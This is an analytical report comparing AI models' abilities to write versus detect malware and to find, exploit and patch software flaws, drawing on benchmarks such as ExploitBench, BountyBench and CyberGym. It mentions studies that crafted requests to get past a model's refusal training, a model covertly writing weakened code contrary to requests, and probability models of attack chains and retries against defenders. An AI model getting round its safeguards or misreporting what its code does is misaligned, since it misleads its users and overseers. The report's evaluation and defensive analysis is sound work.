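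Field reports suggest that attackers make limited use of the most conspicuous kinds of AI malware. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, analysed 405 samples that involved AI in some way. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's Cortex XDR security product, and most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or submissions from researchers. However, the collection included malware that only imitated an AI company's brand, and it would miss ordinary-looking malware whose author had used a chatbot. It therefore can't show how much of today's malware a model helped to write.

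### How refusals change the scores

Refusals can make a model look worse at writing malware than it is. If *c* is the chance that the model complies with a request and *w* is the chance that its code works when it does comply, a test that counts only working programs measures

success rate = *c* × *w*

A model that complies with one request in ten and writes working code in 80% of those cases would score 8%. A model that always complies but writes working code only 8% of the time would get the same score, despite being much worse at programming. Someone who got around the first model's refusals could expect a success rate closer to 80%.

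Counting refusals may not be enough to estimate *c*, as Netskope's work shows. GPT-4 openly refused the researchers' requests at first. According to TechRadar, GPT-5 accepted the requests but wrote code with safer functions, sometimes doing the opposite of what the researchers had asked. A grader who checked only whether the code worked would see a failed attempt. A newer model could therefore appear worse at writing malware even though its general programming had improved.

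Refusals can also make a model seem worse at writing malware than at detecting it. Developers have good reason to let a model help security staff with suspicious files, even if they train it not to write malware.

Published studies may also err in the other direction. Hortea and colleagues designed their requests to get past Claude's refusal training, and Akil and colleagues chose a model they could run themselves. Their results are closer to *w*, and a casual user of an ordinary chatbot would probably have less success.

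### What the detection tests measure

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), which Meta and the security company CrowdStrike published in September 2025, is one of the main tests of malware analysis. The researchers ran known Windows malware on an isolated computer and recorded what it did. A Meta model drafted 609 questions about the recordings, and security experts checked and edited the questions. The models being tested had to interpret the recordings, which could be long enough to fill the entire input of some models.

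The models answered 23% to 34% of the questions completely correctly, compared with 0.63% for random guessing. These figures were corrected after a group at Microsoft found a bug in the original code. A question could have several right answers, and a model got credit only for selecting all of them and nothing else. With ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 90% of the time would get only about 35% of questions completely right, if its errors were independent. A model could therefore score 34% and still be fairly good at judging individual options.

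Models that reason before answering gained much less here than they do in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them to reason about this kind of evidence, which would fit the broader pattern that models improve most at the tasks they are trained on. The tests predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores don't measure how well current models do. The study also gives no scores for human analysts, so a low score could just mean that the questions were hard.

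The most important limit for detection is that every file was malware. The questions were about what a malicious program had done, so a model that considered every program malicious would lose no marks for it. Deason and colleagues argue that the results are also relevant to detection, since a detector has to interpret the same kind of records. That is reasonable for recognising malicious behaviour, but a test with no harmless files can't measure specificity, so it can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm.

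In *Fixing What You Broke*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Slubowski (2025) used AI-generated malware to compare several AI models with conventional detection services, including VirusTotal. He concluded that the models were significantly better at detecting the malware, and that ChatGPT was the best of them. The abstract gives neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how large the advantage was or whether it came with more false alarms. Because the study compares detectors with each other, it also can't show whether any one model is better at detecting malware than at writing it.

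Slubowski's finding affects how to read the evasion studies. A file that gets past an antivirus scanner might not get past a language model, and neither Akil and colleagues nor He and colleagues report testing their altered files on one. If language models can detect signs of malware that conventional scanners miss, a sample could count as a success in these studies and still be easy for the model that wrote it to identify.

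### Why detection has to meet a different standard

Suppose a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity scans 1,000,000 files, 100 of which are malicious. It catches 99 of the malicious files, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* now the specificity, the share of alarms that are real is

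*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

When malware is this rare, better sensitivity barely helps. Catching all 100 malicious files would add one real alarm to the 99 and leave the 9,999 false ones. Better specificity makes a large difference:

| Specificity | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
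| 99.999% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

Accuracy can hide the problem. The 99% detector classifies 99% of the files correctly, but a program that called every file harmless would classify 99.99% correctly and catch no malware. Davidson and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their tests of facts by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. On that measure, the detector scores about −1 percentage point. This understates the detector's value, since missing malware usually does more harm than checking a harmless file, but it shows why accuracy on an evenly balanced test is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

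A detector that is too unreliable to check every file can still be useful later in the process. If a second detector with the same error rates examined only the 10,098 flagged files, it would flag 98 of the malicious ones and about 100 harmless ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the two detectors' errors are independent. In practice, both may flag the same harmless programs, which would leave more false alarms.

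Errors matter less in writing malware than in detecting it. A writer can discard programs that fail and needs only one that works. At the best small model's success rate of 5.1%, 44 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success at that part of the program, so a model that usually fails could still be of some use to an attacker. A detector has to judge every file, usually without finding out at once whether it was right. If it wrongly flagged one harmless file in a hundred, it could overwhelm the people who check its alarms. Models that search software for flaws create a similar problem when they flag code that programmers have already fixed.

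Testing detection also takes far more samples than testing writing. A hundred attempts give a reasonable estimate of how often a model writes working code. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 harmless files without a single false alarm.

### A test that would compare both abilities

None of these studies tested the same model on both writing and detecting malware under the same conditions. Hortea and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on writing malware, while Deason and colleagues tested older models on interpreting recordings. Any claim that models are better at writing malware than detecting it, or the reverse, is therefore an inference from separate studies with different models, dates, files and standards of success.

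A paired test would give the same version of a model the same tools and computing budget for both tasks. On an isolated system, the model would write programs to a set of specifications, and an automatic check would record how many worked on several kinds of machine. The testers would use a version without refusal training, or at least report refusals and deliberately weakened code separately from failures due to lack of ability.

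The same model would then examine a large collection of files with no information about their origin. The malicious files should include programs written by the model itself, by other models and by people, because a model might recognise its own style without being good at detecting malware in general. The harmless files should include programs that do similar things for legitimate reasons, such as backup and remote-support software. Testers would also run conventional scanners on the same collection and compare how much malware each detector caught at the same low rate of false alarms.

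Human experts would also need to do both tasks to show whether the model's abilities are unusually uneven. A model that wrote working malware 80% of the time and caught 60% of malicious files would not necessarily be jagged, because people might also find detection harder. If experts with similar writing scores caught 95% of the files at the same false-alarm rate, the model would have an unusual weakness in detection. If they also caught 60%, the difference would come from the tasks.

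## How does ability vary across finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws?

Research on software flaws comes closer to a paired test than the malware studies do, because several benchmarks test whether the same model can find a flaw, exploit it and fix it.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Within two days, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argued that much of this ability already existed in small, cheap models. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. He divides the work into five steps:

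1. Searching a codebase, which may have hundreds of thousands of files, for code worth examining.
2. Spotting what is wrong with that code.
3. Triage of the suspected flaws.
4. Writing a patch.
5. Building a working exploit, which defenders need less often than the other four.

### Spotting a flaw in isolated code

AISLE took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the function that contained each one, and showed it to eight models. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no way to run the code.

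The FreeBSD flaw is 17 years old and fairly simple. The operating system copies data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the data fits. All eight models found it, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download and that costs about $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw is 27 years old and much subtler. It depends on what happens when the numbers that track network data grow so large that they start again from zero. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained it partly. Qwen3 32B had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, but its answer described the OpenBSD code as "robust".

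In a third test, AISLE gave more than 25 models a short, harmless Java program. The program appears to put a visitor's text into a database command, which could let the visitor change what the command does, but it discards the text first. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 detected that the text never reached the database, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the GPT-4.1 models and GPT-OSS-120b did not.

A model's size was a poor guide to whether it would get the Java question right. GPT-OSS-20b beat its larger relative, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three runs, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in all three. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6, one of the newest and strongest, clearly succeeded. Fort describes the results as close to inverse scaling, in which smaller models do better than larger ones. His data don't support that as a general rule, and one short program can't establish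 how size affects a skill.

AISLE also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the usual defences were missing. Their answers were plausible in outline. Mythos's attack had been too large for the available memory, so Mythos delivered it in pieces. When AISLE described this problem to the small models, none proposed that solution, but several suggested others, which AISLE did not test.

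### Recognising a fix

After publication, a reader named Chase Brower reported that GPT-OSS-20b still found a vulnerability in the patched FreeBSD function. AISLE then showed six of the models both versions of the function, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code.

| Model | Harmless Java code | FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on the patched function | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) |
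|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Wrong | Found | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Right | Found | 3 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wrong | Found | 1 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right | Found | 3 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Wrong | Found | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Right | Found | 3 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Wrong | Found | 2 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Right in 3 of 4 runs | Found | 1 of 3 | F |

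(The totals of 18 leave out Gemma, which AISLE ran only once on the patched code.)

Sensitivity was therefore 100% and specificity 33%. The effect of an alarm on the odds that a flaw is real is

odds after the alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = odds before × 1 / (12/18) = odds before × 1.5

If one function in 100 has a flaw, a detector with these rates would flag that function and 66 of the 99 harmless ones. A flagged function would then have about a 1.5% chance of having a real flaw, up from 1% before the check. As with the malware detector in the previous section, perfect sensitivity is of little use when flaws are rare. Its main benefit would be letting a reviewer skip the 33 functions the detector didn't flag.

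The factor of 1.5 is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the patched function differs from the flawed one only by an added check, and most functions in a codebase look much less like a known flaw. Fort acknowledges that the prompt may also have pushed the models towards reporting a vulnerability by asking about them.

Still, this is a good example of a gap between adjacent tasks. A programmer who knew the original function was unsafe because it lacked a length check would normally see that adding one made it safe. The models often wrote that an attacker could get past the check with a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length in a form that can't be negative. They had probably matched the code to a familiar dangerous pattern without working out whether the danger was still there.

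GPT-OSS-120b made no errors on either version, but three runs on harmless code are too few to show it is reliable. A model that raised a false alarm half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three runs.

### Objections to AISLE's tests

The most important objection is that AISLE had already done the searching. It gave each model the right function out of millions of lines of code, along with hints. In the OpenBSD prompt, it told the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is the central idea of the flaw. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone, but replies that a well-designed system would narrow the search in much the same way. That is reasonable for isolating the code but less convincing for the hint, because a system that hasn't yet found the flaw has no basis for choosing that hint.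 Giving the same hint for every function would probably produce many more false alarms.

The number of trials was also small, and the OpenBSD grades come from one answer per model. AISLE did the grading itself, and its boundary between success and failure is debatable. It gave Kimi K2's partial explanation an A− and a tick but counted Gemma's B+ as a failure. AISLE published the full transcripts, so others can check the grades, but the small sample remains a problem.

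No model in the tests built or ran an exploit. Fort says the tests don't show that open models could find and attack the FreeBSD flaw by themselves. He accepts that building exploits may depend more on the strongest models, but considers it less relevant to defence.

AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE's business is building such a system. He is open about this interest. He cites the company's record of more than 180 externally confirmed flaws as evidence that the approach works. That record shows that AISLE's system finds real flaws, but it doesn't measure what a small model contributes, because the system includes human expertise and models of several sizes.

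### From one function to a whole codebase

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) seems to contradict AISLE. On 17 April, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the same two flaws. It ran each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on the function alone, without AISLE's hints.

| Runs whose main finding was in the right function | Whole file | Function alone |
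|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw | 1 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| FreeBSD flaw | 2 of 40 | 31 to 35 of 40 |

(The range is there because Semgrep's text and table disagree about DeepSeek R1.)

The second column is a generous measure, because picking the right function is easy when only one is shown. For the OpenBSD flaw, only 4 of those 32 answers contained all three parts of the explanation. In one of the four, DeepSeek R1 described the flaw correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

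Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run on the isolated function, with no hint beyond the choice of code. Semgrep didn't count these answers as fully correct because they left out the exact size limit, and it summarises its experiment as showing that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". The two companies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. Models from early 2026 could usually spot the simple flaw in isolated code, had more trouble with the subtle one, and mostly missed both when given a whole file and a plain prompt.

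Semgrep's repeated runs also show that a single answer proves little about a model's ability. Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in one of eight runs, so a test with a single run would probably have graded it below its best answer.

AISLE's next experiment removed the help with searching. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase through three stages. A cheap model writes a briefing about the file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence against it. The scanner can't run programs or choose where to look next.

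The team tested six models on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the patch. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the unpatched file and falsely reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the patched one. At those rates, a report would multiply the odds of a real flaw by 13, compared with 1.5 in the earlier test. The figure of 13 is a rough estimate, because one more false report would have halved it.

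Three of the models were the same in both experiments, which allows a closer comparison:

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B | Flaw found | False alarms after the patch | Effect of an alarm on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, one request | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | × 2.25 |
| Whole file, scanner with triage | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | × 6 |

The scanner made these models miss more and raise fewer false alarms. GPT-OSS-20b improved most on the patched code, from three false alarms in three runs to none. However, the second experiment counted only false alarms about this flaw, so any others a scanner raised elsewhere in the file would not affect the score.

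GPT-5.4 put the FreeBSD flaw first in 2 of 8 runs when Semgrep gave it the whole file with a plain prompt. AISLE's scanner, using the same model, detected the flaw in 3 of 3 runs. AISLE didn't require the flaw to be the main finding, so the criteria differ, but the harness probably explains much of the improvement. Vidoc Security, which split code into chunks for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, also argues that public models already have the abilities Anthropic described.

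AISLE then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic triage. With help from coding assistants, AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began to fix it, and the security team was still investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Fort doesn't give the share of findings that proved false, so it's unclear how much work it would take to check them. He also says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

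GPT-5.4-nano also could not reliably produce its findings in a standard data format, so AISLE had to write a lot of software to read its output. A programmer who could find an old memory bug in an operating system would have no trouble using that format.

Ranking flaws by severity remains unreliable even with a much stronger model. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by up to 30% across repeated runs. Tenable sells competing tools, but its conclusion that people must spend a lot of time checking the output fits AISLE's experience with a cheap model.

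### Detecting, exploiting and patching the same flaws

The studies so far mostly concern two famous flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws that had earned their finders cash rewards, drawn from 25 real software systems. Each flaw became three tasks. In Detect, the agent had to find a flaw without being told what to look for. In Exploit, it had a full report of the flaw and had to attack a test copy of the system. In Patch, it had to remove the flaw without breaking the system. Agents got up to three attempts at each task.

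Two models ran both in a commercial coding product and in a simpler harness that the researchers had built:

| Model and harness | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3, researchers' harness | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking), researchers' harness | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

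Both models look much better at patching than at exploiting in the commercial products, but they were slightly better at exploiting in the researchers' harness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial products help with patches because they include tools for editing code. The researchers' simpler harness also limited each attempt to 50 calls to the model, which would make long tasks harder. Refusals may have widened the gap, since o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and 0.37% in the researchers' harness. These results therefore show o3 to be better at defence than attack only in the commercial product.

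The agents scored low on Detect in both harnesses. They did much better with more information, as the critics of AISLE's hints would expect. When Zhang and colleagues told them the general type of weakness and nothing more, the total value of the flaws they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

All of these models date from 2025. In the same year, the best agents on *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 flaws, managed to trigger only about 20% of them, even with a written description of each flaw. (The project also uncovered 18 cases in which developers' own patches had been incomplete, so people find patching difficult too.)

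A successor study, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the patch-only task, an agent received a crash log and the input that caused the crash. In the end-to-end task, it received only the code, and had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it and produce a patch that passed the project's own tests. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

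| | Patch only | End to end: found and triggered a flaw | End to end: also patched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

Most end-to-end failures happened before the patching stage. Once these models had triggered a flaw, they fixed it 92% to 97% of the time. The older models that Shi and colleagues tested on a smaller set did so 58% to 77% of the time. These percentages cover flaws that the agents found themselves, which may be easier to fix than average.

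With a cost limit, GPT-5.4 appears far better than Opus 4.6 at finding flaws, but almost all of that difference disappears when the limit is removed. Opus was more expensive, so it reached the limit before it had finished searching. The limited results are therefore a fair comparison of value for money but not of ability. The harness also affected performance. An earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, completed 10.6% of the end-to-end tasks in Claude Code but 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative that used up the model's memory by reading entire files.

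An agent didn't have to find the flaw the researchers had in mind. GPT-5.4 fixed some flaw in 65.9% of cases, but its patch removed the original one in only 22.2%. The other flaws were real, so fixing them was still useful, but the score doesn't measure the chance of finding a particular flaw.

The patching scores may also be somewhat too high, because a small share of the patches passed the automatic tests even though they blocked the crash without fixing its cause. Shi and colleagues recommend that people review the patches before using them.

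### Building a working exploit

For many flaws, making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models got from the first to the second on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. V8 confines that code to a sandbox, a restricted area meant to protect the rest of the browser's memory. The models received a description of each flaw and its patch, so the benchmark tested exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

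The researchers divided the process into 16 capabilities, which automatic checks could confirm. Each of nine models had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each run. Here is how many of the 41 flaws six of the models could take to each point:

| | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran code of their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
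| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos is somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5 in the first column, but the difference is much larger in the last, so a test that covered only the first would understate it. Anthropic calls the step out of the sandbox a "capability cliff". Semgrep's *Mythos* says the model's biggest improvement was in building exploits, although the company is sceptical of some other claims about the model.

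Published counts differ, but Mythos is far ahead of GPT-5.5 in both versions. The Decoder reports a leaderboard on which Mythos reached the highest level for 21 flaws with occasional hints, and GPT-5.5 for two. Lee and Brumley's own count is 16 for Mythos with hints and none for GPT-5.5. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models for the leaderboard, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

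Lee and Brumley also changed the harness. With reminders to keep working, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox for 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. When run in Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code. Neither change brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos.

The harness had a much larger effect in a later experiment. Kang, Gwon and Park noticed in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) that models often stopped working on ExploitBench long before they ran out of turns. They tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from Xiaomi, on the 21 flaws that Mythos had fully exploited in the benchmark's earlier results. The score is the average share of the 16 capabilities that the model demonstrated in at least one of three runs.

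| Harness, with up to 2,000 turns | MiMo's score |
|---|---|
| Run ends when the model stops | 32.4% |
| Harness asks it to continue and summarises long histories | 53.3% |
| Harness also restarts it after repeated stops and marks "impossible" conclusions as unproven | 67.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the same flaws, but in runs of only 300 turns, so the comparison doesn't show that MiMo is the stronger model. Mythos scores 100% because Kang and colleagues chose only flaws it had solved. MiMo's improvement is more informative. It sometimes completed steps that it had concluded were impossible earlier in the same run. A tester who stopped when the model did would have measured its tendency to continue as well as its skill.

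Newer models probably perform better than these results show. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* page lists Claude Fable 5 at 78%, but it gives no breakdown by step, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the counts above.

Attacking a whole network involves a different mix of skills, including finding a way in and moving from one computer to the next. The UK AI Security Institute tests this on simulated networks. On network attacks and hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos, despite its much weaker results on V8. An attacker in a network can often use known weaknesses or stolen passwords, and may never need to build a difficult exploit. The tests may also have been too easy to show a difference. Epoch AI points out that scores on many early benchmarks used to compare the two models were close to the maximum, and that the gap became visible on newer ones such as ExploitBench.

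### One flaw in curl and 271 fixes in Firefox

The evidence about Mythos's ability to find flaws is less consistent. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test websites for security flaws, reported that Mythos was substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. Mythos clearly beat GPT-5.5 when both had to work from the code without testing the live site. XBOW also noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run, which could make it the better choice for most work.

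Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) tested models on four codebases with 144 confirmed access-control flaws, which let one user reach another user's data by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and came 15th out of 17. Claude Opus 5 came first with 38.2%. Of the flaws Mythos reported, 80% were real, which was the fifth-best result.

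The ranking reflects differences in how the models were tested as well as differences between the models. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models got a prompt for this task. Semgrep also graded Mythos with an AI judge and the others with a fixed matching rule. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Mythos in one of three harnesses, and the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5 across them. Semgrep sells one of the harnesses, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of harness matters, but the result fits the other evidence.

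Mythos also produced very different results for two well-known projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, expected a long list of flaws from a Mythos scan and got one, of low severity. He called the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months, and credited Mythos with 271 of them.

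Mythos found one flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox, but neither number measures how good it is at finding flaws, because nobody knows how many there were to find. If curl had two flaws left and Firefox had 2,000, Mythos found half of the flaws in curl and about 14% of those in Firefox.

There are good reasons to expect fewer flaws in curl than in Firefox. Curl is much smaller and does a narrower job, mostly moving data between a computer and a server. Firefox also has to run programs from untrusted websites, display many kinds of media and keep sites apart from one another. Curl's developers have rewritten the average line more than four times, and several AI tools had already scanned the code. Stenberg says those tools had found a dozen or more flaws, though he concedes these may have been the easier ones to find. AISLE alone reports finding five officially registered flaws in curl.

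The amount of work may also have differed, since a single scan involves less work than a team using a model for a month. A fair comparison would run Mythos and an older model on the same version of each program, with the same budget, and count the confirmed flaws and false alarms from each. Without that comparison, the Firefox result is strong evidence that Mythos was useful on a large codebase, but weaker evidence that an older model would have found far less.

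### Which differences come from the model?

A gap between two steps isn't a fixed property of the model if it disappears or reverses when the harness changes. In BountyBench, the gap between exploiting and patching reversed for both models that ran in two harnesses. Most of the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at finding flaws also depends on the harness. Semgrep's ranking of Mythos on access-control flaws can't be separated from the harness at all.

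The difference between triggering a flaw and fully exploiting it is more robust. It appeared in all the public models that Lee and Brumley tested, and changes to the harness reduced it but didn't remove it. But people also find the later steps harder. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these V8 flaws, even though the patch is already public. A model that can crash V8 but can't take control of it may therefore be no more jagged than a typical programmer. The results do show that a model's success at triggering flaws is a poor guide to how far it will get in exploiting them.

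The gap between finding and patching has a similar explanation. An agent with a crash log can narrow its search, and a human developer would also rather start from a good bug report than from half a million lines of code. Experts given the same information and time might show the same gap.

Recognising a flaw but not its fix is the best candidate for real unevenness, because both answers depend on the same few lines of code and the same knowledge. AISLE's scanner greatly reduced these errors, so its users might rarely notice them, but anyone who pasted a function into a chatbot and asked whether it was safe would still run into them. The evidence comes from one function and a handful of mostly small models. Researchers could find out whether the weakness is common, and whether people share it, by giving the strongest current models and a group of security reviewers the same test on several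 hundred flaws and their patches.

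## Does uneven ability favour attackers or defenders?

Suppose a model can build a working exploit for 60% of the flaws in a test and write a good patch for 90% of them. The higher patching score may not give defenders an advantage in practice, because an attacker can get into a network with one working exploit, while a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. At least five conditions besides the scores affect which side gains more from the same model.

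### Five conditions besides the score

People get more use from an unreliable model when its work is easy to check. Attackers usually have the advantage here, because it is easier to confirm that an exploit works than that a patch breaks nothing.

Defenders can use an automatic test to confirm some flaws, such as memory errors that make a program crash. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied companies that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. Their disclosures of such flaws rose by about 130% relative to those of Chinese companies, which had no access. On the same comparison, disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose by about 105%. Defenders can therefore benefit from the model without an automatic test, at least if they are large companies with security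 staff.

Mistakes are also usually more serious for defenders than for attackers. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that an attacker can usually adjust a failed attack and try again. A defender's false alarm may interrupt a service that people need, and a missed attack may let an intruder in. The difference is smaller when someone is watching the network, because a failed attack can reveal the attacker.

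*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared attack and defence in contests where AI agents attacked live opponents and defended their own systems, with points for keeping services running. The two were nearly equal under those rules. But the paper recommends that future tests include the delays of real patching, such as staged updates and conflicts between software packages. Those delays mainly slow defenders, so a contest without them may overstate how well defence works.

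A model's weakness at one step matters less to people who can do that step themselves. A model that finds flaws but can't build exploits might help a criminal group with an experienced exploit writer far more than it helps a beginner. Among defenders, a large software company has staff to triage the model's reports, while a volunteer who maintains a small project alone may not have the time. Relying on a person also limits how many attacks a group can attempt. If the expert needs a day for each exploit, the group can attempt only about 20 attacks in a working month, however fast the model does everything else.

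Deployment takes much longer for defenders than for attackers, whose attacks take effect when they run them. A patch takes effect one machine at a time, after each owner has tested it and resolved any conflicts. Guo, Potter and colleagues found research on using AI to write patches, but none on using it to deploy them, and no benchmark for deployment.

The last condition is access. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos kept it from most potential attackers, but also from independent security researchers and every company in China and Russia. Cheaper public models can do some of the same work, as AISLE's scans showed, so the restrictions didn't give the companies Anthropic chose a monopoly on AI.

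### How one weak step affects an attack

Consider a hypothetical attack with five steps: studying the target, finding a flaw, building an exploit, getting into the network and copying the data. A model succeeds 95% of the time at four of the steps but only 20% of the time at building the exploit. If one failure ends the attack, its chance of success is

*P* = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.16

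Improving the strong steps would barely help. Even if the model did all four perfectly, the attack would succeed only 20% of the time. Improving the weak step makes a large difference:

| Who builds the exploit | Success at that step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 20% | 16% |
| A better model | 80% | 65% |
| A human expert | 95% | 77% |

The original model averages 80% across the five steps. A smoother model that scored 80% on every step would complete the attack 33% of the time, about twice as often as the original. So unevenness makes this model less dangerous on its own than its average suggests, but more dangerous when used by an expert who can do the step it does badly. If the expert built the exploit, the smoother model would complete the attack only 39% of the time, compared with 77% for the uneven one.

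The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, and that the attacker can't retry any step. Real attacks often break both assumptions. A badly defended target may make several steps easier at once, and complete success is then usually more common than calculated.

Retries can make an even bigger difference. If each try at the exploit is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is

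1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>*n*</sup>

Five tries raise the model's chance of building the exploit to 67% and of completing the whole attack to 55%. Ten tries raise its chance of completing the attack to 73%, and with 14 it does as well as the human expert.

These gains depend on the attacker being able to recognise a working exploit and survive the failures. Suppose the attacker keeps trying until an exploit works or the defenders notice and block the attack. If each failed try has a chance *d* of alerting them, the step eventually succeeds with probability

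0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*d*)

The whole attack then succeeds 81% of the time if defenders notice no failures, 58% if they notice one in ten, and 27% if they notice half. An attacker who can test exploits on a private copy of the software avoids this risk of detection.

Retries don't help if the failures aren't due to chance. A 20% success rate could mean that the model can exploit one flaw in five every time and can never exploit the other four. Ten tries at the same flaw would then leave the attack's chance of success at 16%, and the attacker would do better to try another target. Across 20 independent targets, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%. To find out whether failures are due to chance, testers have to run the model several times on each flaw and report the results for each flaw separately.

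Mosk reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, Mythos would need a success rate of about 96% on each to finish that often. Adding one more step with a 20% success rate would reduce the chance of completing the attack from 30% to about 6%. The network had no active defenders, so the test didn't measure how well Mythos would do if a mistake could end the attack.

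### From discovery to an installed patch

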